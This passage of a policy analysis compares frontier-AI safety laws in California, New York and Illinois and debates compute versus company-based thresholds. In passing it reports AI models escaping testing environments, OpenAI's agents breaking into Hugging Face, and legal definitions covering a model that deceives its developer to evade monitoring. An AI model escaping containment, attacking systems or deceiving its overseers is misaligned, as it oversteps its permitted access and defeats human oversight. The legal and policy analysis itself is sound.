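The revenue threshold counts affiliates, so an acquisition can change a laboratory's tier immediately. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys a laboratory with $40 million, the natural reading is that the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer when the sale closes, because the two companies' combined revenue in the previous year was far above the threshold. A laboratory that raises billions of dollars from independent investors and sells nothing stays in the lower tier however large its models become. This is the hardest result of a revenue threshold to justify, because such a laboratory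 can easily afford to assess its models.

For most companies, though, SB 53 is easier to apply than South Korea's three-part test, because both thresholds are numbers from the company's own records. Outsiders have a harder time telling which companies are covered, because SB 53, unlike New York's law, does not require companies to register, and private companies don't publish their revenue and often don't publish their training compute. A missing framework can therefore be another case of "null compliance".

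### The Department of Technology's recommendations

The Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions, and it can propose criteria other than compute and revenue, such as a model's capabilities. In August 2026, the state's page for tracking that document, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as filed. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, doubts in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that the department will be able to persuade the legislature to act.

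Another part of the state government acted first. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Government Operations Agency published the resulting recommendations on 18 November, separately from the report that SB 53 requires from the Department of Technology.

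The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the agency's report calls for the state to set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". "All" may mean every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, because the same announcement describes independent oversight of "powerful AI models" and the bill that takes up most of the recommendations still applies only to frontier developers. Read literally, the phrase would replace California's narrow scope with one at least as wide as China's. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

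### Verifying what companies publish

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is the most detailed study of how to put SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence. Regulating AI too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 has companies design and disclose their own precautions and has the state check what they say. The report counts which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, along with how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

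Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the law is a critical first step and that California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Several of the people involved had a stake in the design, so their endorsement of the approach is less surprising than the gaps they identify. Two of the study's writers, Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, worked on the California Report, which first proposed "trust but verify". Singer was a lead writer of the report, and Cuéllar, who now works at Anthropic, helped lead the working group behind it.

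*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical. It argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This describes the law that passed more accurately than "trust but verify" does, because the legislature removed the annual audits that would have provided a routine check. California has since enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. These laws could help supply auditors, but the November recommendations still propose making independent oversight mandatory.

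The Attorney General enforces SB 53 by suing for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Breaking its own published promises might cost a company more in lost customers, but only if somebody discovers the breach.

The quarterly summaries of internal risk could give the state some warning. The Reason Foundation worries that they will become a formality, with companies filing them even when nothing has changed. The law partly addresses this by letting a company propose another reasonable schedule. The worry is more plausible on the state's side, because the summaries are useful only if the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, has people who can analyse them.

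Incident reporting has been the clearest weakness so far. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary company disclosures.

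The doubt comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the attack did not qualify on any of these grounds. That argument would have been much harder under the July 2025 version, which also counted a loss of control that caused property damage or financial loss.

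### AB 1 would measure spending instead of revenue

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend California's rules to more companies and to model development. It would do so by changing both of SB 53's thresholds.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The new threshold would match the EU's threshold for systemic risk and cover many more models. Developers that sell in both California and the EU could then use one compute estimate for both laws.

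The second change would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. Company A's training run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP shows how large the combined effect of the two changes could be. Under SB 53, A is not a frontier developer. Its run takes 25,000 chips for 90 days, or 54 million chip-hours, which cost $108 million at $2 an hour. If spending on chips counts, A would go from owing no duties to owing the strictest in the bill, even if it had never sold anything.

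Spending is in some ways a better measure than revenue. It includes a well-funded laboratory with no sales, and it leaves out a large retailer or bank unless that company spends heavily on frontier AI itself. A developer can also predict its research budget more easily than its sales. But frontier AI research, unlike revenue, is not a standard item in company accounts. A company would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary or a shared cluster of chips to count, and it would have a reason to keep the total below $100 million.

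The larger group would also have more duties. Frontier developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The definition of such an incident would include losses of control like those of the past summer. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

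Mowshowitz, who endorses AB 1, reports that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz also expects the bill's technical problems to need fixing, so its definitions may change before a vote.

### SB 27 and the very large developer

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. It would add a third category, the "very large frontier developer", for companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The spending total includes computing and staff pay. Because the 12-month period is rolling, a growing company could enter the category at any time.

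The duties go well beyond safety assurance. From April 2027, a very large developer could use no more than a set share of its computing power for frontier research. After finishing a frontier model, it would also have to wait before using the model to automate its own research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait. These companies would also have to publish reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divide their computing power.

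The most careful examination of the bill's scope is *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of its co-sponsors and support the bill because they want AI development to slow down. They still find several ways for a company to fall outside its scope. On their reading, only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold. A company that spent $900 million on such models and $300 million on smaller ones would therefore not be covered, despite spending $1.2 billion in total.

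A company inside the category could also do its automated research with models below 10^25 FLOP, which neither restriction covers. Lifland and colleagues think training methods are improving so fast that a new model under the threshold could outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow. They recommend removing or revising this exemption, which would make SB 27 more entity-based because the restrictions would apply to the company whatever the size of the model it used.

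Selecting companies by size creates another problem, which removing the model threshold would not solve. A start-up below $1 billion could use a very large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the start-up's computing would not count towards the developer's limit. The developer might then obtain the results through a contract or a purchase. To prevent this, the state would have to regulate what the developer's customers do with the model, which a size threshold is meant to avoid.

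Enforcement would also start slowly. The bill would not require independent verification of the companies' reports until 1 October 2028, and Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. For the first 18 months, the state would rely largely on a company's own accounting to learn whether it had passed $1 billion.

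## Registration of large developers in New York and the Illinois law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 but also requires large developers to register with the state, which will publish their names. Registration opened in November 2026. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 that has its own registration rule and requires a yearly audit.

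### From compute spending to revenue

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments to bring the act closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

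The amendments replaced the whole text. The original is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the replacement is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Any AI model above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in computing, or a model distilled from one for more than $5 million | A foundation model above 10^26 operations, whatever it cost |
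| Large developer | Has spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, with its affiliates |
| Duties for smaller developers | None | A basic report on each model, and incident reports |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | No such rule |
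| Registration | None | Compulsory for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The 2025 version measured a developer's size by its cumulative spending on training. Developers would have calculated this from average published cloud prices in the United States, whether they owned or rented their chips. This is simpler than measuring all research spending, as California's AB 1 would. Because the total could not fall, a developer that passed $100 million would have remained large, whereas a company can lose that status under a revenue threshold.

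Company A from the California example earns $400 million in 2026. Training its March 2027 model costs about $225 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the 2025 version of the Act would have given A the full set of duties. Under the amended Act, A has only the basic duties until January 2028.

Other developers gained duties. The 2025 version would not have applied to a company that trains a model just above 10^26 FLOP for $84 million, but that company now has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents.

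The amendments also removed a clause on distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Distillation is a problem for any compute threshold because the smaller model may take far less computation to train than the original. The 2025 clause addressed this only for companies that were already large. A company that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model would have trained a "frontier model", but it would have had no duties until its total spending on such models passed $100 million. Under the amended Act, a small distilled model is not a frontier model, no matter who trains it.

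The amended Act also drops a rule from the 2025 version, under which a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took over the duties of a large developer. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. On the natural reading, a company that buys only the model has no duties, while the seller is still a frontier developer even though it no longer controls the model.

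The amended Act is much clearer than South Korea's about companies further down the supply chain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, licenses or hosts other developers' models or builds applications on them. In the running example, this excludes the reseller C and the law firm D. It also excludes B, as long as B does not train A's model further.

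### What a large developer has to file

The Act assigns its administration to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Governor Hochul had announced the office's first full-time hire only that September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

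From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the office's costs. Because the rule includes development, a company that trains a model in New York purely for its own research must register as well. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what the statement must contain:

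- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
- a contact who answers for inquiries from the office and other authorities, and two further contacts.

The ownership rules are stricter for private companies. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, and everyone who owned that much in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must name only those who own at least half of the developer. An independent laboratory must therefore disclose more about its investors than one inside a listed technology company.

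The statement need not list the developer's models, their training compute or the company's revenue. The developer must renew it whenever "ownership of the frontier model" changes, after any material change to the information in it, and otherwise every two years. The office can hardly check for a change of ownership without knowing which models the company owns. It can correct this itself, since it designs the form and can require more information.

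Rather than charging a fixed fee, the department divides the cost of administering the law among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". The Act does not specify whether those shares are equal or depend on a company's size. If the work cost $3 million a year and were shared equally, each company would pay $500,000 if six were registered and $300,000 if ten were. Registered companies therefore have a financial reason to tell the office about a competitor that has not registered.

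The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without details of their contact people. The Act leaves open whether the list will also show the developers' owners. A customer such as B will be able to check that A accepts its status as a large frontier developer, but the list need not show which of A's models are above the compute threshold. China's list is more useful in this respect because it names the filed services.

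A company that fails to file, or files false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, in addition to any unpaid share of the costs. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, which is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for any company large enough to have to register. The penalty clause refers to "a large frontier model", which the Act does not define. A court would probably take it to mean a large developer's frontier model, but a company could contest a fine because the term is undefined.

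The fine for operating without a statement is therefore weaker than the ban suggests. The 2025 version allowed the Attorney General to seek court orders against violations, but the amended Act mentions only penalties, though it leaves remedies under other laws in place. The Attorney General might argue that a missing statement is a document the company failed to "transmit", which would raise the maximum penalty to $1 million.

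Growing companies also have a timing problem. Company A becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, and the Act gives it no grace period. From that day A may not operate its model in New York without a statement, so it would have to file in December, before it qualifies. The office could solve this by accepting early statements.

### Frameworks, reports and incidents

Registration does not require a company to assess any risk. The safety-assurance duties are in other sections of the Act and mostly match California's. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, include risk summaries in the report on each new model, and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so a company that complies in California should have little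 new to write for New York.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by postponing its formal conclusion. BSA had complained that South Korea's draft notice leaves this starting point unclear. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

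However, the amendments narrowed the definition of an incident. The 2025 version covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the escape of its parameters, and the critical failure of technical controls, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face could well have met that test. The amended Act uses California's definition, and it is doubtful that the break-in would count under it. If it does not count, the company would not have to report it, and the shorter deadline would make no difference.

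The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the Act but face no penalty under it.

Attorney General Letitia James announced a special enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, while she was still hiring for it. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) adds that the unit will investigate potential harms and help develop policy. The office within the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. It cannot change the compute or revenue threshold, but from 2028 it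 must recommend any changes to the law in a yearly report.

### Companies that do not file

New York's register relies on companies' own statements, so it can list only companies that have concluded the law applies to them. New York's office cannot designate a company, whereas the European Commission can designate a model. The Act also does not expressly allow the office to demand compute or revenue records from a company that has not filed.

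This is a minor problem for the best-known developers. A company with more than $500 million in revenue that has trained a model well above 10^26 FLOP will know that it meets both conditions, and journalists and competitors would notice if its name were missing. Other companies could more easily stay off the list, by mistake or on purpose:

- A developer close to the compute threshold may fall on either side of it, depending on which computation it counts.
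- A laboratory with few sales of its own may overlook the revenue of its affiliates. The ownership details in a disclosure statement could help the office notice this, but the office receives them only from companies that have already filed.
- A foreign laboratory that lets anyone download its model may not consider itself active in New York, and may have no assets there from which the state could collect a fine.

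Smaller frontier developers do not appear on the list even if they comply fully. The office therefore has no official record of which smaller developers should be sending it basic reports and incident reports.

The published list reduces the problem by letting outsiders compare names with estimates of training compute. If a publicly traded company's accounts show revenue far above $500 million and its model is clearly above 10^26 FLOP, its absence from the list is strong evidence of a breach. For a private company, the uncertainty of "null compliance" remains. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office, which may alert it to an unregistered developer, but only after an incident has occurred.

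The office could use its rule-making power to require every company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP to notify it and state its revenue. The office could then check which of these companies are large, and would also know who the smaller frontier developers are. The Act allows additional reporting of information that will "facilitate safety and transparency", and a short notice seems to fit that purpose. The rule would still depend on companies reporting their compute honestly, but a company could no longer offer the excuse that it had misjudged its revenue or its affiliates.

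### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, now Public Act 104-0538. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) dates the signature to 6 July 2026, while *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) dates it to 7 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two tiers of developers, with the same thresholds, as the California and New York laws.

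John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The statutes fit his grouping, but they differ in how the state finds out who is covered and whether anyone checks what companies publish.

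| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed at least every two years | Renewed at least every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

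The introduction to Latham & Watkins' alert suggests that California also requires disclosure statements, but the alert's comparison table correctly shows that only New York and Illinois do.

Large developers in Illinois must register with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security from 1 January 2027, the same day registration begins in New York. The rule is nearly identical to New York's, in that large developers may not operate in the state without filing a statement, and they share the administrative costs. Their frameworks are not due until a year later, but a large developer that releases a model in 2027 must already summarise the assessments it made under its framework. Developers with a framework for California can use that one.

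The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which a large frontier developer must arrange from January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer may require that they be read on its premises and not copied.

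The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. California's law lacks this routine check.

The audit checks compliance, so a developer with a vague framework might pass more easily than one with precise commitments. Illinois adds to this risk by requiring a developer to state only how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

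The Act limits the audit to the section that covers the framework, the model reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on false statements, although Latham & Watkins describes the audit as covering the Act's requirements generally. The 72-hour reporting rule is in another section, so the audit does not cover it. An auditor would still examine part of a company's handling of incidents, because the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to them, and the company must follow its framework. The audit does not cover registration either, and a company that wrongly believes the law does not apply to it will not hire an auditor.

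Latham & Watkins expects the pool of auditors to be small at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The state is also poorly placed to judge an auditor's work, because the developer only has to give officials the redacted report, even on request.

Illinois also makes smaller additions. Large developers must let employees report concerns anonymously and give those who do monthly updates on the resulting investigation. They must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would help outsiders compare companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act also bars local governments from regulating AI.

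New York lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule in place of its duty to report incidents, but not its other duties. Illinois lets them do so for all their duties under its Act, provided that the federal rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

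## The dispute over regulating companies or models

California, New York and Illinois all use both a model's training compute and a company's revenue to decide who owes safety duties. Some researchers would drop the compute threshold and regulate the few companies that spend the most on advanced AI, whatever models they train. Others would keep it as the main filter, because a company of any size might train a model with dangerous abilities.

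*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for regulating companies. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it two months before California passed SB 53. The proposal covers only the new kinds of risk that the most advanced systems may create, such as help with biological weapons or AI that deceives its developer. It leaves narrower tools, such as software that processes insurance claims, to other laws.

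### Why the model may be the wrong unit

One argument for regulating companies is that some risks don't come from any single model. An AI product may combine several models with other software, and its abilities also depend on how much computing power the company uses to run it. Some dangers have little to do with any model's properties. For example, a foreign government could steal an unpublished training method, or a disloyal employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Models that might not be alarming alone could also be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has a powerful agent with no special knowledge of biological threats and a much weaker model that has such knowledge.

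They then argue that model-based definitions go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047 used a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

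A compute threshold also forces lawmakers to settle technical questions that keep changing. They have to decide whether to count computation twice when a training run fails and restarts, and what to count if a model keeps learning after release. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, they also have to decide whether the law covers a smaller model built on that design. Two states could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered.

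*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave substantial parts of a project out of the total if the rules excluded repeated work and abandoned branches. The European Commission already lets developers leave out failed experiments.

It is becoming hard to say what counts as a single model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that companies now change their models' parameters almost every week. He would instead regulate the whole company, including all its models and its research practices.

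The final step in the argument is that large developers are easier to identify than dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. This group changes more slowly than the technology, and legislators without technical training can keep track of who is in it.

One argument in the dispute rests on a comparison of AI with medicine and finance. US law generally regulates medicines product by product, because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. It regulates many financial firms as companies, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. The comparison with banks suits a developer that runs its model on its own computers, updates it and defends it against new attacks. It suits open-weight models less well, because anyone can download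 their parameters, and a downloaded copy is outside the developer's control, much like a pill that has left the factory.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider basing duties directly on dangerous abilities. They object that researchers still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. This approach would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would trigger the duties.

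Rules based on use have different weaknesses. A model's tendency to deceive people can arise in training, where its eventual users can neither see nor correct it. Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, could have required an employer to write an impact assessment after using a language model to help draft a job description.

### A trigger based on research spending

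Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on general-purpose AI would count, meaning models that a developer trains on large and varied data with the aim of matching or surpassing typical human thinking. Lawmakers could choose a different amount or count only spending on computing.

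The sample's $1 billion threshold is high. A company that spent on little else could pay for eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, at about $112 million each, without reaching it. In practice, developers also pay researchers and run many experiments, so they would reach it with fewer such runs. A single 10^26 FLOP run would exceed the $100 million threshold in California's AB 1.

A developer might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, for example in banking and employment law. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. This answer is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for independent partners, such as the start-ups that could weaken SB 27.

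The proposal does not fix the duties that would follow. Its two authors say they may disagree with each other about them, and describe a range instead:

- At the light end, a company would disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities it finds.
- A stricter law could require a risk-management plan, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the riskiest decisions.
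- At the far end, the state could license and continuously inspect AI laboratories, as it does nuclear power plants.

They are more definite about how disclosure should work. A covered company would report regularly on every model it is training, storing or using, and state whether it has found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase its AI's abilities substantially or add a serious risk. This would apply whether the company described the decision as releasing a model, changing one or building one into a new system.

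Regular reports would also cover older models. Under SB 53, a company that grows past the revenue threshold can keep selling these models without publishing an assessment. A covered company would still have to judge which increases in ability are "substantial," so uncertainty about which decisions are major would replace some of the uncertainty about what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring abilities remains difficult, but prefer that problem to arguing about where one model ends and another begins.

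### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds start from scaling laws, the measured relationship between training compute and the errors a model makes when predicting text. More compute reduces those errors fairly smoothly, but practical abilities improve less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions could barely do arithmetic, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Regulators can't list in advance everything a larger model will be able to do, but they can require the developer of an unusually large model to check its abilities.

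The same article lists several practical advantages. Measuring training compute takes less judgement than testing for dangerous abilities. Developers cannot reduce it much without weakening the model. Cloud companies already bill by chip-hour, so a regulator could compare a developer's figures with billing records, at least where the developer rents its chips.

The article recommends using the compute threshold as a first filter to decide which models to test, because tests are expensive. Tests of a model's abilities come closer to measuring risk than compute does, but evaluators have no standard method and can reach different results.

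Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends this two-stage approach after the veto of SB 1047. Without a filter, regulators would have to require tests of every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly do serious harm, and many start-ups could not afford the tests. A filter would leave only a handful of large developers paying for tests, and the state would restrict a model only if its tests found a problem.

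Arnold and Bernardo (2025) compare the two approaches in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California Report. They conclude that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, are better than thresholds based on the developer, arguing that the special problems of advanced AI come from the models, while the organisations that build them vary considerably. They also point out that models often differ in training compute by a factor of ten or more, so most companies will know which side of a threshold they are on.

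The most serious objection to a company threshold is that a small laboratory can train a dangerous model, as the example of DeepSeek suggests. If the laboratory is foreign, an American regulator may also have difficulty checking its spending or revenue.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. The investment firm a16z, which funds start-ups, favours revenue thresholds because they identify companies that can bear heavier regulation. A small company's limited means are a good reason to spare it expensive paperwork, but they do not show that its model is safe. This objection applies more to California's revenue threshold than to the Carnegie proposal, because research spending pays for the chips, staff and experiments that produce new abilities, and so is closer than sales to the source of the risk.

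Defenders of compute thresholds also stress that developers can estimate compute before training. This gives compute little advantage over research spending, which the Carnegie wording counts as soon as a company plans it. A spending threshold would also continue to exempt small companies as chips became cheaper, whereas each year more of them can afford a fixed amount of compute.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

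Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, before developers released most of the models now in use. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule out that they exceeded it. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts growth in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* does the same for models above 10^25.

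| Training compute | Date | Number of models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 33 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30, with a range of 10 to 80 | Forecast by Epoch AI |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 235, with a range of 61 to 528 | Forecast by Epoch AI |

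Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle many more models or raise the threshold over time. Its forecast for 10^26 FLOP may undercount the models a law might cover, because it includes only publicly known models that meet the group's criteria for importance and counts a training run once even if the developer makes several products from it.

The number of companies will probably grow more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models on the list came from 12 developers, and a regulator can review one company's safety practices for all its models at once. The growing number of models is therefore a stronger argument against requiring separate paperwork for each model than against using compute to decide which companies to cover.

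Revenue can also be a poor measure of a company's AI work. The 12 developers include the Saudi oil company Aramco, whose revenue comes overwhelmingly from outside AI, and the start-up Inflection.

Outsiders cannot always tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. When a developer publishes too little about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but its other estimate is 3.8 × 10^26, about six times higher. California and South Korea use a threshold between these two figures, so public information does not show whether GPT-4.5 exceeds it.

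The forecast for 10^26 FLOP may also have been too high, because it assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing by a factor of 4.6 a year. OpenAI departed from that pattern with GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that the company used less compute for GPT-5's pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, than for its predecessor's. The earlier pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about half that. But companies have become more secretive about compute, so there may be larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

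### Capable models that need less training compute

Caputo (2025) explains that compute thresholds were supposed to work because training the best models required enormous resources. Regulators could watch the few companies that had those resources and use scaling laws to predict roughly how capable the next model would be. He saw growing evidence that these conditions were ending, because developers were getting less from larger pretraining runs and more from other methods.

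New figures from Anthropic support his conclusion about regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with much less. These compute figures include the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there adds that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10^26, because the statement covers only "most" of them.

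Most of Anthropic's releases in 2026 were therefore below the threshold for SB 53's risk-assessment duties. A laboratory that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable its models were.

McCandlish's statement deserves some weight because it does not obviously serve Anthropic's interests. He acknowledged that publishing the figures hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, and he expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He expects this because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, although he does not have their figures.

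Pretraining itself has continued to improve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a large drop in prediction errors for a Claude model that Anthropic had finished in November but not released. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms. Caputo was therefore right that training compute was becoming a weaker guide, but better pretraining methods are part of the reason.

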